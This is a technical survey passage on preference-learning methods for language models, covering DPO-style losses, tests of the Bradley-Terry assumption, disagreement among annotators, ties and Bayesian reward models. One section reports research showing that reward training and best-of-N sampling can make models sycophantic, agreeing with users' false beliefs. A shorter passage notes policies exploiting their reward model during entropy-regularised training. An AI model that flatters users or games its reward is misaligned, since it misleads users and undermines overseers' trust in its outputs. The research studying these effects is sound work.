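Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, put DPO and IPO into one family. Choosing the better of two responses is a classification problem, so any standard classification loss f can be applied to d = βΔ. They prove that the resulting policy is the one RLHF would reach with a reward model trained on the same loss, provided that both stages find the global optimum. One member of the family is SLiC, another alternative to RLHF from 2023, which uses the hinge loss of support vector machines. (Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, call this family ΨPO, but Azar and colleagues' Ψ transforms a probability of winning, not the gap d.)

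A loss f is the negative log-likelihood of a model of forced choices only if exp(−f(d)) and exp(−f(−d)) add up to 1 at every gap d, because one of the two responses has to win. The logistic and probit losses meet this condition. For the hinge loss, the sum is 0.74 at a gap of 0 and 1.14 at a gap of 1, and multiplying the loss by a constant or adding a constant to it does not make the sum 1 at every gap. The other four losses in the table also fail the condition.

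The third column gives the gap that minimises each loss for a single pair when a share p of people prefer the first response. Tang and colleagues list all these losses except the probit, which has the same general form.

| Loss f(d) | Method | Fitted gap d | Value at 75% | Value at 99% | Likelihood of a noise model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ln(1 + exp(−d)) | DPO | ln(p/(1 − p)) | 1.10 | 4.60 | Yes, Gumbel noise |
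| Probit, −ln Φ(d) | Probit form of DPO | Φ⁻¹(p) | 0.67 | 2.33 | Yes, normal noise |
| Squared, (d − 1)² | IPO | 2p − 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 | No |
| Truncated squared, max(0, 1 − d)² | None | 2p − 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 | No |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − d) | SLiC | 1 if p > 1/2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Exponential, exp(−d) | None | ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) | 0.55 | 2.30 | No |
| Savage, 1/(1 + exp(d))² | None | ln(p/(1 − p)) | 1.10 | 4.60 | No |

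A loss can recover the right probabilities without being a likelihood. The Savage loss is the squared error of the predicted probability, so with plenty of data it leads to the same log odds as the logistic loss. It levels off at 1 for large errors, so it is not convex, although Tang and colleagues present the family as convex. The hinge loss discards the strength of the preference. The squared loss amounts to linear regression on labels of +1 and −1, which would be a likelihood if people gave numerical answers with normally distributed noise.

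The shape of a loss also determines how strongly it keeps the policy near the reference model. For small gaps, every smooth loss in the table behaves like a squared loss, and the strength of this pull depends on the ratio of the loss's second derivative to the magnitude of its first derivative, both at zero. This ratio is 1/2 for the logistic loss, 0.80 for the probit and 1 for the squared loss. At larger gaps, the squared loss narrows the gap, while the logistic and exponential losses keep widening it, though their gradients weaken as it grows.

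Tang and colleagues tested the losses on a summarisation task, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. They trained a policy with each loss at many values of β for 20,000 steps and evaluated it every 2,000. Performance rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The squared and truncated squared losses did best at a β of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. The exponential loss has the same ratio at zero as the squared loss but behaved more like the logistic loss, which suggests that the tails matter more than the curvature at zero.

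After tuning, all the losses reached similar peak performance at a similar KL divergence from the starting policy. In a further comparison, with Google's PaLM 2 language model as the judge, the choice of β also mattered more than the choice of loss. The large differences in odds for near-unanimous pairs therefore need not produce large differences in average quality, although neither experiment included the probit loss.

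### What the losses estimate with unlimited data

DPO assigns each pair of responses a difference between their scores, so its values for 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1 must add up to zero for any three responses. Without this constraint, minimising the logistic loss would make each value the log odds of the preference. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how far the log odds of real preferences depart from the constraint. They add the log odds for the same three comparisons, square the sum and average the squares over triples of responses. The result, called the triangle-curl, is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds.

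| Preferences | Sum of log odds | Square |
|---|---|---|
| A over B 75%, B over C 75%, A over C 90% | 0 | 0 |
| The same, but A over C 91.1%, as in Case V | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| The same, but A over C 75% | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| The same, but A over C 50% | 2.20 | 4.83 |

The third row has a consistent order but still violates the model. The second row comes from fixed utilities with normal noise, so the probit loss would fit it exactly. A wrong link function can therefore cause some of the triangle-curl, though only a tiny amount in this example.

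Wills and colleagues bound DPO's excess loss with two terms, one for the limits of the network and one for the triangle-curl. A larger network can make the first term as small as desired but leaves the second unchanged. More data does not remove the second term either.

They also prove that a low loss guarantees a minimum share of pairs in which the trained model raises the preferred response's probability relative to the other response's, compared with the reference model. If the expected loss is within 0.005 of its minimum over all possible functions of pairs, this share is within 10 percentage points of the best achievable.

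This guarantees little about what the model will write. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 10% and the rejected one 40%, and training changes these to 5% and 10%. The ratio of preferred to rejected probability has doubled, and with β = 1 the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.41. But both responses have become less likely, the rejected one is still twice as likely as the preferred one, and the total probability of all other responses has risen from 50% to 85%. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same objection to IPO, whose loss also controls only the ratio.

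Several research groups have observed DPO lowering the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) reproduces the effect in a small constructed example and traces it to extrapolation. When the set of possible reward functions is restricted, fitting the observed responses can wrongly imply a high reward for responses outside the data. A large β limits the damage but also limits how much the policy learns.

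Methods that draw new responses during training have an advantage when the preference data omit some responses. Suppose people have compared responses A and B, but C does not appear in the data. If the policy can set each probability separately, the DPO loss constrains only the ratio of A's probability to B's, so C can have any probability. In RLHF, the reward model's score for C is also an extrapolation, but the KL penalty is computed on the policy's own responses, so it rises if the policy starts to produce C too often. Raheja and Pochhi report more generally that DPO and IPO need data covering the responses of every candidate policy, while online reinforcement learning needs data covering those of the best policy.

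### Other targets

DPO takes the RLHF objective for granted. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) starts instead from an ideal language model π* and assumes that people's choices reveal it:

P(a beats b) = π*(a | x)^γ/(π*(a | x)^γ + π*(b | x)^γ).

This is a Bradley-Terry model with utilities γ ln π*. Maximum likelihood gives the loss −ln σ(γ ln[π(y_w | x)/π(y_l | x)]), which contains no reference model. The divergence between π* and the estimated policy shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons, provided that π* is among a finite set of candidate policies, the rewards are bounded, and the data cover the responses π* would give.

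Under this assumption, standard RLHF generally has the wrong target, because its optimal policy is proportional to π_ref × (π*)^(γ/β), which normally differs from π* however much data there is. But the new target, π*, depends on γ, which the comparisons can't determine. If people prefer a to b 75% of the time, π* favours a by 3 to 1 for γ = 1 and by 9 to 1 for γ = 0.5. The choice of γ, which sets how sharply the ideal model favours good responses, is therefore as arbitrary as the unit of utility.

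Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive the same loss by replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely. The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r/α), where α is the weight of the bonus, and the normalising term cancels as it does in DPO. This loss is the core of SimPO, a popular method that uses no reference model. SimPO also divides each log-probability by the response's length and requires a margin between the two responses, but neither addition follows from the derivation.

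SimPO works well on fixed data sets. Çağatan and Akgün then used the entropy bonus in online reinforcement learning, training policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with a separate reward model. The policies often learned to exploit the reward model. At 2.8 billion parameters, no run with the bonus improved on its starting model, even at low learning rates, while training with a KL penalty stayed stable at a learning rate ten times as high. Training with the bonus did succeed at 1 billion parameters, but setting the bonus to zero worked about as well.

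## Tests of the Bradley-Terry assumption, 2022 to 2026

DPO and standard reward models use the Bradley-Terry likelihood, which assumes that all annotators share one utility for each response, that the link function is logistic, and that annotators can always choose between two responses. Researchers have tested these assumptions with proofs, simulations and real comparisons, and some have asked whether language-model training needs this likelihood.

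### Many responses, few comparisons

The Bradley-Terry model is easiest to justify in a tournament, where a small number of players meet many times. Chatbot leaderboards are close to this. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives the example of a leaderboard with 130 language models and 1.7 million comparisons, where each model took part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average.

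In reward-model data, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N ln N comparisons. For 10,000 responses, N/2 is 5,000 and N ln N is roughly 92,000. A reward model can work with fewer comparisons because it computes each score from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response, instead of estimating every score separately.

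Sun and colleagues prove that this works in principle. They consider a neural network that takes fixed embeddings as input and is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. If the true reward is smooth enough and training comes close to the best possible fit, the predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons n grows. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the bound on the error shrinks as

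n^(−s/(s + d)),

where d is the number of dimensions of the embedding, and s is larger for smoother and more regular rewards. With s = 4 and d = 10, halving the bound takes about 11 times as much data. With d = 1,000, it takes 2²⁵¹ times as much. Embeddings of language often have thousands of dimensions, so the theorem does not explain why reward models work with tens of thousands of comparisons.

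The theorem also applies when the two responses answer different prompts. Sun and colleagues argue that comparing only responses to the same prompt has no inherent advantage, and that comparisons across prompts can be better. Such comparisons would also determine the additive constant for each prompt, which ordinary RLHF data does not fix. However, annotators would face harder questions, such as whether a good poem is better than a good proof.

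Sun and colleagues also describe what the model assumes about annotators. In their version, each annotator adds a personal bias to the utility of each response and always picks the response with the higher total. The randomness comes from which annotator answers, so the noise in the link function is disagreement between people. This noise must have the same distribution for every pair of responses.

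### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only order consistency, meaning that it ranks responses in the same order as their true utilities. The gaps between its scores may be distorted, because its purpose is to identify good responses. The Bradley-Terry loss achieves order consistency, but so do other losses, and the researchers propose using an ordinary binary classifier instead. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six language models, two data sets, six levels of label noise and different amounts of annotation. They conclude that classification is an effective and more flexible alternative, since it works with any standard classifier.

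The simplest such classifier takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The predicted log odds of winning are the response's score. If responses A, B and C have Bradley-Terry strengths of 4, 2 and 1, and people compare every pair equally often, A wins 73% of its comparisons, B 50% and C 27%. The last two columns of the table show how often a policy would produce each response if all three were equally likely under the reference model and β = 1.

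| Response | Bradley-Terry score | Classifier score | Policy, Bradley-Terry | Policy, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 1.01 | 57% | 67% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 29% | 24% |
| C | −0.69 | −1.01 | 14% | 9% |

The order is the same, but the classifier's gaps are larger, so its policy favours A more strongly. Whether this matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives an exact formula for the result, in which the rewards matter only through each response's rank among the possible responses. Order consistency is therefore enough for best-of-N sampling, but not for training with a KL penalty, where the policy's odds of choosing one response over another depend on the size of the gap between their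 rewards.

A classifier of this kind can also get the order wrong if some responses face stronger opponents than others. Suppose A, B, C and D have strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1, and people compare only A with B, B with C, and C with D. B and C each win half their comparisons, so the classifier scores them equally, although B is twice as strong. The Bradley-Terry fit accounts for opponents' strength and recovers the right scores.

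### The wrong link

If every response has one utility but the true link is not logistic, the Bradley-Terry fit still gets the order right, provided people compare every pair equally often and give plenty of answers. Under any increasing link, a response with higher utility has a better chance against every opponent, so it collects more wins. When all pairs are compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry scores follow the order of the win totals.

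When preferences don't follow a logistic link, a fitted Bradley-Terry model usually gets the gaps between responses' scores slightly wrong. For example, with a linear link, the probability of preferring the better of two responses is P = 1/2 + d/2, where d is the difference between their scores. If three responses are spaced 0.4 apart, people prefer the better of two neighbours 70% of the time and the best response to the worst 90% of the time. The fitted Bradley-Terry model predicts 73% and 87%.

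When people compare only some of the pairs, even the order can change. Suppose they compare only A with C, B with D, and D with C. B's lead over C is then the sum of B's lead over D and D's equal lead over C.

| True link | A's true lead over C | B's true lead over C | A's fitted lead | B's fitted lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.94 |
| Probit | 2.00 | 2.10 | 3.76 | 3.52 |

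B is better than A in both rows, but the logistic fit ranks A first. It gives too much weight to A's single one-sided comparison, because log odds grow faster than the true utilities when one option almost always wins. The true utilities of A and B are close, so choosing A loses little utility here.

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, avoid the problem with a training method that works without a known link function. The algorithm makes a small random change to the policy's parameters and shows the judge N pairs of batches of results, each pair with one batch from the old policy and one from the new. If the new policy wins most of the votes, the algorithm moves the parameters in the direction of the change, and otherwise in the opposite direction. It ignores the size of the majority, which depends on the exact link function.

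Zhang and Ying prove that the method converges to a policy that no small change would noticeably improve, if the link is smooth, increasing and symmetric. They also report that it performed well in experiments where the assumed link was wrong. However, the method needs more comparisons. One part of the error shrinks only as N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many pairs in each round.

Each batch also has to contain enough results, because single comparisons can mislead when the link is unknown. Suppose the old policy always receives a reward of 3, while the new one receives 10 with a probability of 40% and 0 otherwise, for a higher mean of 4. If the true link is logistic, a judge who sees one result from each policy prefers the old one 57% of the time, but a judge who compares the averages of ten results prefers it only 33% of the time. With a linear link, the judge would prefer the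 new policy more often even in single comparisons. Larger batches reduce the dependence on the link, though Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to average many results accurately.

### A group difference that changes sign

Shapira and colleagues studied when training makes a language model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with a user's false belief. They measured bias in the preference data using every pair in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. For each pair, they converted the share of people who prefer the agreeing response into log odds, then averaged the results. If the Bradley-Terry link is correct, this average equals the mean reward of the agreeing responses minus that of the correcting responses. If this difference is positive, weak optimisation of the reward makes the policy more sycophantic.

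They then constructed a case where the Bradley-Terry model doesn't hold and the sign changes. Responses a and b agree with the user, and c and d correct the user. The average log odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the fitted Bradley-Terry reward is 0.07 lower for agreement than for correction. The preferences form a cycle in which b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94%, and c beats b 64%. No increasing link function can fit this cycle, so the reversal doesn't come from choosing the logistic link over the probit.

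The fitted reward may not be the misleading number here. The agreeing responses win only 48% of the comparisons between the groups, so the negative gap matches the majority of the answers. The average log odds are positive mainly because of the near-unanimous preference for b over d.

The group of responses that wins most comparisons can have the lower mean reward, even when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. Suppose all correcting responses have a reward of 0, 90% of agreeing responses beat them 60% of the time, and the other 10% beat them only 2% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of the comparisons, but their mean reward is −0.02.

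Shapira and colleagues also prove that the reward gap has the same sign as the bias when the bias is large compared with the model's error. If all probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted model has an average error of 2 percentage points, average log odds above about 0.22 guarantee a positive reward gap. In the counterexample, the average error is 17 percentage points.

Real reward models often favour agreement. The researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Three public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher mean score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made another language model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. The researchers used different instructions to generate the two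 kinds of response, so differences in style may explain part of the gap in scores. If the labellers themselves prefer agreement, a better link function won't correct the result, because the reward model will be reproducing their preferences accurately.

### Testing the fit on real comparisons

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, developed a test of whether any set of utilities could have produced a given set of comparisons, for a link chosen in advance. It has four steps:

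1. Split the comparisons of each pair into two halves.
2. Fit the utilities to the first half by maximum likelihood.
3. Use the second half to estimate the squared difference between the true and fitted probabilities, and add up the results over all pairs.
4. Reject the model if the total exceeds the 95th percentile of the totals from simulated data that do follow the model.

The third step has to allow for chance. Suppose the fitted probability for a pair is 60%, and the first option wins 8 of the 10 comparisons in the second half. The squared difference between 0.8 and 0.6 is 0.04, but some difference would be expected from only ten comparisons even if the model were correct. Subtracting the expected effect of this variation, 0.018, leaves 0.022. The corrected value can be negative, but on average it equals the squared difference between the fitted and true probabilities.

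Makur and Singh applied the test to the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, starting with the five most frequently compared language models and increasing the number to 21. They repeated it with many random splits of the data. For small sets, about 10% of the splits gave a total above the threshold, compared with the 5% expected if the Bradley-Terry model were correct. For 21 language models, about 60% did. The Thurstone model followed the same pattern, so replacing the logistic link with the probit would not correct the poor fit. They suggest that rating systems use groups of about nine language models.

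Part of the increase may come from the test becoming more sensitive as the number of language models grows. In Makur and Singh's simulations, the threshold for a complete set of pairs was about 0.75n/k for n options and k comparisons per pair. With 200 comparisons per pair, the most they used, the test would reject the model at a root-mean-square error of about 3.1 percentage points for five language models, 2.2 for nine and 1.4 for 21. A rejection with 21 language models therefore shows that the Bradley-Terry model isn't exact, but its predictions could still be accurate enough for a leaderboard.

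The test also doesn't identify why a model fails to fit. Makur and Singh recorded which response appeared first and treated the two orders as different comparisons, so a tendency to prefer the first response counts against the model. Cycles, differences in taste and unequal noise could also contribute. In a test on basketball results from the 12 teams with the most games, both models fitted the data over short periods but not over many seasons. One fixed score can't describe a team whose strength changes, and neither model allows for home advantage.

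Most reward-model data can't be tested this way, because the method needs repeated comparisons of the same pair. A leaderboard also averages over many prompts, while a reward model has to predict preferences between individual responses. A good Bradley-Terry fit on a leaderboard is therefore weak evidence for using Bradley-Terry in RLHF.

### When people want different things

A random utility model can still hold when people disagree, since normally distributed differences in taste can produce the probit link. Problems arise when people fall into groups that disagree about some pairs and agree about others.

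Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone answers without noise, and people compare every pair equally often.

| Comparison | Actual preference for the first | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted scores are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. Most people prefer A to B, but B ranks first because the fit depends only on win totals, and B wins 70% of its comparisons overall, against 60% for A.

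An option's average chance of winning is called its Borda score, after the voting rule, or its soft-Copeland score in preferential Bayesian optimisation. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues that covers the general case. If preferences depend on something the learner can't observe, such as who is answering, and the pairs are drawn uniformly, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by Borda score rather than average utility.

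One argument for this ranking is that B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 40% of people. But a developer who wants the highest average utility can't rely on it. If the majority gets 1 less utility from B than from A, and the minority gets 10 less from A than from B, then B has the higher average. If the two figures are swapped, A does. The comparisons are the same in both cases, so no method can determine from them alone which response is better on average.

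The ranking also depends on what else is in the data. If nobody had written C, the fit would put A above B. (IPO's score has the same dependence, and near-duplicate responses can cause it too.)

Voting theory offers conditions for judging such results. One requires that an option a majority prefers to each of the others rank first, and the example violates it. The weaker Pareto condition requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option rank higher. The Bradley-Terry fit satisfies the Pareto condition when each response has its own freely fitted score, people compare all pairs equally often, and each person's answers are consistent. The fit can violate the condition when the reward has to be a weighted sum of features.

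For example, suppose everyone values accuracy, but people disagree about formal language. For 60% of people, the utility of a response is its accuracy minus twice its formality. For the other 40%, it is its accuracy plus twice its formality. They compare two pairs equally often:

- The first response in one pair is 1 unit more accurate and 1 unit more formal than its rival. Only the second group prefers it, so it wins 40% of the time.
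- The first response in the other pair is 1 unit more accurate and 4 units less formal than its rival. Only the first group prefers it, so it wins 60% of the time.

Let w_1 be the weight on accuracy and w_2 the weight on formality. The fit then solves

w_1 + w_2 = ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 and w_1 − 4w_2 = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

The solution is w_1 = −0.24 and w_2 = −0.16, so the learned reward penalises accuracy, which everybody wants. The difference in formality is four times as large in the second pair, but people split in the same proportions on both pairs. Under the model, a larger difference in formality should produce a larger majority, so fitting the same split in both pairs requires a negative weight on accuracy. Adding pairs that differ only in accuracy would help, but the weight stays negative until they make up about 8% of the data.

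Ge and colleagues studied reward learning this way in 2024, in a setting called linear social choice, and found that fitted Bradley-Terry models can violate basic conditions of this kind. The example exaggerates the danger, because a neural network is much more flexible than a weighted sum of two features. But a reward model still has to generalise from the pairs people have compared, and their disagreements can distort what it learns about a quality that everyone values.

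### Cycles

Groups with consistent rankings can also produce a cycle when their answers are pooled. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 65% of the time and C to A 70% of the time. Most people prefer B to C, but the two have the same number of wins, so the Bradley-Terry fit gives them equal scores and A a slightly lower one.

Munos and colleagues proposed an alternative based on game theory in a 2023 paper, which Sun and colleagues list among those that question the Bradley-Terry model in practice. A preference model takes two responses and predicts which one people will prefer, without scoring each one separately. Two players then each choose a response, and the player whose response people prefer wins. The aim, as in the online version of IPO, is a Nash equilibrium, so that no opponent wins more than half the time.

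In the example, the equilibrium policy produces A 33% of the time, B 44% of the time and C 22% of the time. Each response does equally well against this mixture. A's win rate, for instance, is 10 percentage points above even against B and 20 points below even against C, but B appears twice as often as C. The optimal Bradley-Terry policy with β = 1 and an even reference model produces A 29% of the time and B and C about 35% of the time each. A policy that always chose B would beat this Bradley-Terry policy 52% of the time.

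If all the preferences come from one shared utility, always choosing the best response is an equilibrium, so the game adds only the extra computation of processing pairs instead of single responses. The equilibrium is also hard to interpret as a guide to quality, since in the example it produces A a third of the time although A has the lowest win total. Its advantage is that it doesn't hide a cycle behind equal scores. How much this matters depends on how common strong cycles are. A failed goodness-of-fit test doesn't show how common they are, because many other departures from the model can also make the test fail.

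### Ties and forced answers

The Bradley-Terry model assigns no probability to a tie, but the Rao-Kupper model from the discussion of margins does. With strengths v_i and v_j and a margin of ln θ, it gives

P(i preferred) = v_i/(v_i + θv_j),

where θ is at least 1. The Davidson model of 1970 instead makes the probabilities of i, j and a tie proportional to

v_i, v_j and ν√(v_i v_j).

In both models, ties are most common when the options are equally strong. The models give different results when a developer removes the ties or counts each one as half a win for both sides. Forcing undecided people to guess has the same average effect as counting half-wins. In the table, the strengths are 4 and 1, so the true gap is ln 4 = 1.39. Both models are set so that two equally strong options tie a third of the time (θ = 2 and ν = 1).

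| | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger option preferred | 67% | 57% |
| Tie | 22% | 29% |
| Weaker option preferred | 11% | 14% |
| Bradley-Terry gap, ties removed | 1.79 | 1.39 |
| Bradley-Terry gap, ties as half-wins | 1.25 | 0.92 |

Removing ties does not distort the estimated gap between v_i and v_j under the Davidson model, because the odds of i beating j in the remaining comparisons are still v_i to v_j. Under the Rao-Kupper model, removing ties exaggerates the gap. Counting ties as half-wins shrinks it under both models. A developer who trains a policy with a KL penalty therefore has a reason to record and model ties. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues that found disadvantages to ignoring ties in language-model alignment.

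Flanigan and Si are concerned that people can be undecided for different reasons. Someone choosing whether to save an old sandwich or a plastic bag from a runaway trolley may not care about either. If the choice is between their mother and a thousand strangers, they care a great deal about both and may have no answer they would stand by. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models treat both cases as a small gap in utility. But a small change might settle a choice between two almost equal options, whereas adding one more stranger is unlikely to settle the choice between the strangers and the mother.

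In their model, a person has several priorities, such as saving the most people or protecting family. Each priority ranks the possible decision rules, and the rankings need not be combined into one score. The standard random utility models are the special case where the evidence from all the priorities reduces to a single difference in scores. The researchers simulated people with conflicting priorities who had to answer and did so at random, with a bias, or by always following their most important priority. These forced answers reduced the accuracy of learning substantially by some measures and modestly by others. Allowing people to report that they were undecided greatly reduced the number of questions needed, even if the report didn't distinguish conflict from indifference. Each priority in the simulations concerned one known feature, and the results don't show how well real annotators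 would report their indecision.

Some priorities can't be expressed in separate comparisons. For example, a person may want an automated system to avoid placing most of its harms on one group. Whether a decision respects this depends on all the other decisions, which the person can't see when comparing two options for one case. Flanigan and Si prove that the most extreme priorities of this kind don't affect the answers, so adding more comparisons or changing the link function can't recover them.

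### Preferences mistaken for probabilities

Shi and colleagues studied the effect of Bradley-Terry training on a language model whose probabilities are already accurate. The model, a language world model, reads a description of a situation and a planned action and predicts the probability of each outcome. A judge sees what happened and says which of two candidate outcomes is closer to it. Training then raises the probability of the closer outcome relative to the other. If each outcome is treated as a response, the training loss is the DPO loss with β = 1 and a constant reference model.

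A three-outcome example shows why this can go wrong. Suppose the possible outcomes are 0, 1 and 2, and the true outcome is 0 half the time, 2 half the time and never 1. In each comparison, the judge picks the outcome closer to the true one. Outcome 1 therefore beats 0 whenever the true outcome is 2, and beats 2 whenever the true outcome is 0, so it wins half its comparisons against each. Outcomes 0 and 2 also split their comparisons evenly. If the judge compares all three pairs, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives each outcome a probability of one third, although the true probability of outcome 1 is zero.

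The comparisons contain enough information to avoid the error. Under the judge's rule, 0 beats 1 only when the true outcome is 0, and 2 beats 1 only when the true outcome is 2. Each happens half the time, so outcomes 0 and 2 must each have probability one half, and outcome 1 must have probability zero. Fitting a likelihood based on the judge's rule to the same answers therefore recovers the true distribution.

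The main experiment simulated a robot arm pushing a small cube past an object it should not touch. Each push could end in one of 12 events, defined by the cube's final position, whether it hit the object and whether it fell. The researchers ran each push with 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error, so they knew the exact frequency of every event. They first trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on these frequencies, then continued training with a truthful judge's comparisons. The table shows the results with 64 comparisons per combination of layout and push, using two separate sets of comparisons for each kind of feedback training.

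| Language model | Probability on events that never occurred | Safe pushes wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Bradley-Terry training | 39.0% and 43.1% | 12.8% and 13.2% |
| Training with the judge's rule | 0.5% and 0.6% | 1.7% and 1.5% |

Shi and colleagues calculated before training that the perfect Bradley-Terry fit would put 37.9% of the probability on events that never occurred. The trained language models ended near this level, even with up to 1,024 comparisons per combination. The most likely event usually remained correct, so checking only the top prediction would have missed most of the error.

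The scores again follow how often each outcome wins its comparisons rather than how often it happens. Even their order can differ from the Borda ranking, because the experiment didn't draw candidates uniformly and took most of them from the language model's own predictions. The ideal fit departed from the Borda order in 107 of 153 test conditions. Changing how candidates were chosen hardly changed the amount of misplaced probability.

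The effect of Bradley-Terry training on the robot's decisions depended on which events' probabilities it inflated. The robot pushed only if the predicted chance of a hazard was at most 23%, a limit chosen for the original language model. Bradley-Terry training inflated many of the hazard estimates, so the robot rejected more pushes. With a success worth 100 points and a hazard penalty of 300, this lowered the average payoff by 3.2 percentage points per decision compared with training that used the judge's rule. When the penalty was nine times the value of a success, the inflated estimates acted as a safety margin, and Bradley-Terry training did better by 5 to 6 points. Raising the limit to between 42% and 46% also removed the loss, but choosing the new limit required the true frequencies that the comparisons were supposed to replace.

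Nearly half of the misplaced probability fell on four physically impossible events, in which the cube dropped below the table but ended up on it. Without those events, Bradley-Terry training still put about 29 percentage points more probability on events that never occurred than training with the judge's rule did, but the average loss in payoff fell below 1 point. The size of the error also depends on the 80 simulated combinations, since a rare event may be missing from them. With 252 combinations, the misplaced probability was 34% to 37%.

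The experiment used one small language model and one simulated task. It did not test other values of β or the varying reference model of ordinary DPO. Training with the judge's rule is possible only when that rule is known. The mathematical argument is more general, because the ideal fit depends on the true frequencies, the candidates and the judge, but not on the language model. The argument applies when a developer interprets Bradley-Terry probabilities as the frequencies of events. A chatbot's response probabilities don't have to match such frequencies, so the same training can be reasonable when people compare the quality of responses.

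## Gaussian utilities and Bayesian uncertainty in language-model work, 2022 to 2026

A standard reward model gives each response a score but does not estimate how uncertain that score is. Preferential Bayesian optimisation depends on such estimates, and since 2022 several research groups have tried to provide them for language models. Others have returned to Thurstone's assumption of normally distributed noise to study the choices that language models make.

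### Reward models that carry uncertainty

A Laplace approximation can add uncertainty estimates to an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. In the simplest version, the developer keeps the hidden states fixed and puts a normal prior on the weights of the last layer. If x is the difference between two responses' hidden states, a comparison with predicted probability p adds p(1 − p)xxᵀ to the precision matrix, the inverse of the weights' covariance matrix.

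The earlier reward model's hidden states had two numbers, one for directness and one for length. Suppose each weight has a prior variance of 1, and labellers split evenly on 20 comparisons in which one response is 1 unit more direct and the other is 1 unit longer. The variance of the reward gap for another pair of this kind falls from 2 to 0.18. For a pair in which one response is both 1 unit more direct and 1 unit longer, the variance stays at 2, because the labels so far give no information about the sum of the two weights. The next label should therefore go to a pair of the second kind.

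Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied a Laplace approximation to a small set of added weights spread through the network. They used the resulting uncertainty estimates to lower the scores of responses with uncertain rewards in best-of-N sampling, rather than to choose labels. This reduced the selection of responses that the reward model overrated. The method is a practical one, related to the pessimism that Zhu and colleagues analysed.

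Ensembles estimate uncertainty from the disagreement between several reward models. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained an ensemble on resampled data, with a different random starting point for each member's last layer. Choosing comparisons by the ensemble's disagreement did no better than choosing them at random. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but its disagreement was only weakly related to its errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model.

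An epistemic neural network takes an extra random input, and each value of this input produces a different reward function, so there is no need to train many separate models. If the functions give a response different scores, its reward is uncertain. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) combined such a network with double Thompson sampling. The algorithm draws one reward function at random and picks the response it scores highest, then draws further functions until one gives its highest score to a different response. The labeller compares the two responses. This method reached high performance with far fewer comparisons than the alternatives, but a simulator supplied the answers. Together with the null result from 2022, this suggests that the reduction in comparisons depends on how well the uncertainty estimates track the reward model's errors.

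### Choosing prompts and language models

Some problems in language-model work are small enough for search methods like those of preferential Bayesian optimisation. In *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024) searched for a good prompt by asking a user to compare the results of two prompts at a time. Their algorithm trains a neural network with the Bradley-Terry loss to score prompts. For each comparison, it picks the prompt with the highest score and a second whose score is high or uncertain. It found good prompts with few comparisons, and they also used it for text-to-image prompts and for refining individual responses.

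*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) addressed how to choose a language model for one user's long-term use. The user compares two models' responses to the same prompt. A Gaussian process with the probit link estimates the utility of every available model.

CUPID allows for users who can't say what they want. It gives each language model a separate utility under each of several hidden objectives and tracks the probability of each objective. Suppose two objectives start at 50% each, and the Gaussian process predicts that model A would beat model B 80% of the time under the first and 30% under the second. If the user prefers A, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first objective to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.15), or 73%.

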